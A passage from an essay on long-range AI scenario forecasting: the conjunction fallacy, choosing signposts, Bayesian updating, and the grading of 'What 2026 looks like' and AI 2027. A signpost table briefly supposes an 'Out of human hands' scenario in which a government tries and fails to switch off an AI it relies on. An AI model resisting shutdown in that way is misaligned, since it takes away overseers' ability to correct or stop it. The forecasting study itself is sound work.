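*What 2026 looks like* is the only one of these narratives whose period has nearly passed. Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He correctly expected companies to spend over $100 million on training a model, chatbots to improve their answers by writing notes to themselves, and AI assistants to become useful in about 2026. He thinks that, if anything, he slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through society. He had expected AI to add nothing to economic growth by 2026, and he predicted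 that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots, but the true number is higher.

His worst mistake was his political forecast that AI propaganda and censorship would divide Americans into groups that used separate technology. He also wrongly expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, and assistants to play video games with their users. He now says he should have roughly estimated the games' costs and revenue, because processing video is expensive and the feature would earn little. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that two of his correct predictions came true earlier than he expected. America restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024, and AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025.

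*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years of the story:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share that was fully right fell from 78% to 44% in two years. The grader spent only about an hour on this, relying mostly on intuition, but had the impression that technical predictions did better than those about society. The record is impressive for a story about AI. It offers less reassurance about a story that runs to 2045, since most of such a story would be about how society responds. (*AI 2027* is newer, and the next section covers its grades.)

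The list for 2040 has a different problem, which is that it assumes no singularity. Even if a conditional forecast is accurate, it won't describe what happens if its condition isn't met. About eighteen months after writing the list, Kokotajlo thought its predictions were holding up fairly well, but the assumption looked increasingly unlikely to him.

### Why detail is so persuasive

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that same suspension in 1983. The typical answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The combination can't be more likely, because it is only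 one of the ways the suspension could happen, but the invasion gave people a reason to expect a suspension.

This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. In the researchers' best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller".

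If a story about 2045 has ten steps, each with a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty steps, it is about 12%. A reader who finds each step believable will probably still find the whole story believable.

But a long story can be unlikely even if its ending isn't, because other routes can lead to the same ending. If a second, independent route also has a 35% chance, the chance of reaching the ending by at least one of them is about 58%. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* and gets a tiny number has shown that events are very unlikely to happen exactly that way, which *AI 2027* already acknowledges. To show that the ending is unlikely, the critic also has to estimate the chances of the other routes.

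The AI Futures Project warns that writers, too, can overrate a future they have described in painstaking detail, because the detail makes it easier to imagine. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) adds that planners are more likely to stay too close to their first estimate when they work from a single scenario. Stories can favour worlds that readers can follow. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, expects the real future to be stranger and harder to relate to than the one in the scenario it reviews.

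### Keeping a story honest

The simplest precaution is to ask for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, although it is part of the first. When people were asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% made this mistake. A forecaster can likewise ask how many of 100 possible histories include all of a scenario's main events.

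It also helps to mark which steps the ending depends on. The test is to remove a step and see whether the ending still follows. Here are some steps from a possible story about "Machine economy":

| Step | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|
| AI can do most AI research by the early 2030s | Probably "People still lead" or a later start |
| The number of robots doubles about once a year from 2035 | "Held back" |
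| China and the United States avoid war over Taiwan | "After the war" |
| A Chinese company makes most of the robots | The same ending |
| Strikes close American ports in 2036 | The same ending |

Readers should question the first three steps, because the last two only make the story easier to picture. If each of those two has a 50% chance, the full story has at most about a 4% chance, while the scenario's probability is still 17%. Each story should therefore carry a note that the stated probability applies to the scenario rather than the full story.

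Branches show how a scenario could turn out differently. *AI 2027* has two endings, *Plan A* has short versions of the other four plans, and the Centre for Future Generations gives each of its scenarios more than one ending. The best place for a branch is a step the ending depends on, such as the robots. The writer should give each side of the branch a probability and make sure they add up to 100%, to avoid the inflated totals that Tetlock's experts produced.

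Finally, someone should write the strongest rival story, preferably a person who believes it. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to *AI 2027*. For a story about "Machine economy", the obvious rival is "Held back", in which AI is brilliant but factories, regulators and voters slow it down. That story is harder to make exciting, but it needs as much care and space. "Held back" is the more likely of the two, at 25%, but a reader who gets ten vivid pages on "Machine economy" and one paragraph on "Held back" will probably remember "Machine economy" as the more likely.

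## Checking and revising the forecast as years pass

Most scenarios for 2045 imply earlier events that forecasters can check. The "Machine economy" scenario, for example, requires about two million robots by 2035. Forecasters can list such events in advance, check for them on fixed dates, and revise the scenarios' probabilities based on what they find.

### Choosing signposts

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that would show which scenario is happening. It needs a date, because "robots become common" will eventually be true in most futures. It must also be much more likely in one scenario than in the others. The chances in this table are illustrative guesses.

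| Possible signpost | Scenario it favours | Chance in that scenario | Chance in the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two million capable robots are at work by the end of 2035 | Machine economy | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| By the end of 2033, no outside tester has found an AI that succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person a working year | People still lead | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| By the end of 2035, a government reports that it tried to switch off an AI it relied on and failed | Out of human hands | 20% | 5% | 4 |
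| World population passes 8.7 billion by the end of 2035 | None | 97% | 97% | 1 |

The population figure can test the forecast's baseline, but it can't help anyone choose between scenarios.

A signpost also needs an exact rule for how it will be measured. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Its authors later counted Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the best score achieved by then. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, credits the same model with 80%. Companies often publish several scores for one model, depending on how much computation it used, so the forecaster should say beforehand which score counts.

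Opinions are poor signposts for checking a forecast. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a METR trial in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster but were actually 19% slower.

### Updating on a signpost

Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid and slow AI progress are equally likely. A signpost has a 60% chance of appearing under rapid progress and a 20% chance under slow progress. Out of 200 possible futures, the signpost appears in 60 of the 100 with rapid progress and 20 of the 100 with slow progress. If the signpost appears, 60 of the 80 remaining futures are ones with rapid progress, so the probability of rapid progress rises from 50% to 75%.

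The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence in one scenario ÷ its chance in the other)

The "Machine economy" scenario starts at a probability of 17%, or odds of 17 to 83. If the robots in the table appear on time, its odds triple to 51 to 83, and its probability rises to 38%.

A signpost that has not appeared by its date matters just as much as one that has. In the first example, 40 rapid and 80 slow futures would remain, so the probability of rapid progress would fall to 33%. Forecasters can easily miss this kind of evidence because nothing happens on the day. The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average the original 50%. Anyone who expects the evidence to raise their estimate on average should therefore raise it now.

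Two independent signposts, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would move even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if two coding tests both improve because of the same new model, the second adds little evidence, and multiplying the ratios would exaggerate the total.

Checking a forecast's inputs separately can also reveal errors years before its main prediction can be tested. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published an influential model of when transformative AI would arrive. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold gain and a 243-fold one.

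### How AI 2027 has done so far

*AI 2027* has had more checking than any other long AI scenario, starting with its authors' own. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete story of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the story and, if so, estimate how fast they are moving compared with it.
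4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

In February 2026 they estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The results varied a lot:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
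| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and their model then gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

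In July 2026, after more data came in, they raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. They admitted that the story's section on mid-2026 was "more of a miss", because China had apparently not merged its AI projects as predicted. After METR's study of Anthropic came out, Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI's contribution to AI progress was five months *ahead* of the story.

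A grade below 100% doesn't show that the authors were overconfident, because when they published the story they already expected events to run somewhat behind it. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, their medians were later than the story.

For a forecast of 2045, a pace of 65% instead of 75% hardly matters, since it moves the key dates by only a few months. The method's bigger weakness over that span is that it assumes a single pace for everything, when coding, robotics and laws could all change at different paces.

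### Why authors shouldn't be the only graders

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their data and reasoning, which is more than most forecasters do, but their result still depended on how they combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Across all 15, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%. They thought this gave computing power too much weight, so they grouped the predictions by subject first, which lowered the figure to 58–66%. Another forecaster might have chosen the more flattering method.

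The August update left out the mid-2025 test scores, including the bad miss on SWE-bench. This is reasonable for estimating the current pace, because old results are a poor guide to it, but a record of the forecast's accuracy should keep them.

The forecasters also have to decide which version of their forecast to grade, and a strict grader would use the one they published. The length of coding tasks that AI can handle grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

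The most serious dispute is about how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the forecast and pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland had graded it at 17% of the predicted pace. They replied that the figure was so low mainly because they now think they overestimated the speed-up at the start.

As an invented example, suppose forecasters expected the speed-up to grow from 1.2 to 1.5, but now think it grew from 1.0 to 1.25. Measured from the old starting point, it has covered 0.05 of the expected 0.30, or 17%. Measured from the corrected one, it has covered 0.25, or 83%. The lower figure is better for judging how far the world has progressed through the scenario, and the higher one for judging how fast it is moving. The AI Futures Project says it wishes it had better estimates of the speed-up.

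Outsiders have less reason to be generous, but they face similar choices about which predictions to count. *AI 2027 Tracker*, run by someone with no connection to the authors, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The success rate is 51% of all the predictions, 61% of the testable ones, or 87% of those with a clear verdict. The tracker also lists what would change each rating, which makes it harder for a grader to change the criteria later. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard for a 2024 essay of the same name that predicted AGI by 2027, does the same.

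MIT Technology Review checked *AI 2027* in December 2026 and, according to Newsroom America, found it largely right about revenue, data centre spending, electricity use, coding and hacking, but much weaker on society. For example, the stock market had not risen by the predicted 30%, and the predicted protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington had not happened. Kokotajlo's 2021 story seems to have had the same weakness. A forecast of 2045 is mostly about deployment and transformation, so it needs many signposts for both.

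The article also warned that this might be the last such check. If AI companies come to value their best models more as internal tools than as products, they may stop releasing them, and outsiders would no longer be able to track the most important signposts. Forecasters should therefore include some signposts that are hard to hide, such as electricity use, and press companies to report the rest.

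### Questions and triggers set in advance

A scenario's author can leave the checking to a forecasting platform. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, did this with the two scenarios in AI Pathways. Metaculus hosts forecasting questions about key milestones in each. In "Tool AI", people get many of the benefits of AGI from powerful systems that assist them but have little ability to act on their own. In "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many groups develop technology from the bottom up, with an emphasis on defence and resilience.

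Foresight offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on these questions. That rewards good reasoning rather than accuracy, which is sensible when answers may be years away. In an earlier tournament, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), the longest-range questions resolved only after the organisers had paid the prizes, so they didn't count towards anyone's ranking, although Metaculus thought they might be the most important.

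Milestones like these are useful signposts only if they are unlikely in other futures. Neighbourhood solar and battery systems are part of the d/acc scenario, but they could spread in almost any world. Question writers should therefore also ask how likely each milestone is if the scenario does not happen.

Governments and companies can decide in advance what would make them reconsider a plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either appears, anyone planning for a late arrival of AGI should revisit that assumption.

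Some warn against trip wires, milestones that set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy much. People also disagree about what a milestone means once AI reaches it. A good compromise is to require a named official to hold a review within two months of a milestone being reached, but leave the policy decision open.

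Signposts also become outdated. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was still well below expert level. Todd found that models had nearly solved it by September. Each AI signpost therefore needs a harder one to replace it, and a yearly review may be too slow while AI is changing this fast.

### The end of Global Trends

Signposts are useful only if someone keeps checking them. From the late 1990s the US intelligence community published its Global Trends report every four years. The 2021 edition, with its five scenarios for 2040, was the last. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, and cancelled the 2025 edition. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* describes this as part of a reorganisation that would leave her office with about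 1,300 employees, down from nearly 2,000 in February.

ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of pushing a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team at ODNI had reviewed the draft and concluded that it violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards" and ran counter to the president's national security priorities. The fact sheet does not name the standards or give an example. Poor methods would be a good reason to correct a forecast, but a conflict with the president's priorities is not, because it has no bearing on whether the forecast is accurate.

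Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the Global Trends reports had a political agenda and said the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change without them. Former officials told the New York Times that their climate material had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports both responses and adds that a later government would find it hard to restart the series. Each edition took months of work under one administration and came out early in the next, so a new president would have to rebuild the team first.

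The work of checking a forecast of 2045 has to continue through five American presidential elections. If an institution has a 5% chance of dropping the project each year, it has only a 38% chance of still checking the forecast after 19 years. With three independent institutions, the chance that at least one is still checking is 76%. The forecaster should therefore give the questions, probabilities and grading rules to several organisations, including some outside government and in other countries, and publish them so that anyone can take over the checking.

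### AI systems as forecasters

AI could do much of this checking. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points about a year earlier.

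These results don't yet show that AI can forecast twenty years ahead, because some of the methods behind them depend on recent news and quick feedback. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that systems using more search services tended to score better in a tournament in autumn 2025, but a system forecasting 2045 today can't search for news from the years just before it. Recalibration, which adjusts a system's probabilities with a formula based on its past errors, improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Nobody can yet recalibrate twenty-year forecasts by AI this way, because none of them has resolved.

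Testing AI on old questions is difficult too, because recent training text includes the outcomes of most forecasts from 2006. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 2006, but it would have far less training data and would not be the model anyone wants to use.

Skill on short-range questions doesn't always carry over to longer-range ones, as the superforecasters' misses on AI showed. Many of the winning AI systems averaged forecasts, which should help at long range as it does for people, provided the systems don't all make the same mistake. For now, AI is best suited to updating forecasts on hundreds of short-range signpost questions every day and checking them for contradictions, while people decide what the answers mean for 2045.

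### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops. Sarma and colleagues point to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry used it as a baseline for planning, and companies worked to keep pace with it because they expected their rivals to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI is near can likewise attract money and talent that speed its development.

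A warning can prevent the event it predicts. When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, they also called for an urgent pause or slowdown. If governments and companies listen, the date will pass without the event, and critics may say that the forecast failed.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of happening by 2030 if nobody slows AI down and a 20% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall probability is 65%. If publishing the forecast raises the chance of a slowdown to 50%, the overall probability falls to 50%, even though both conditional forecasts are unchanged.

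Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This keeps the forecasts separate from their effect on policy, but it also gives the forecasters an excuse if they are wrong, because almost any new rule could count as a slowdown. A forecaster should therefore define a slowdown in advance, for example as a legal limit that cuts the computation used in the largest training runs by at least half for a year. Publishing the probability of a slowdown also helps, because people can then grade the forecast whatever governments decide.
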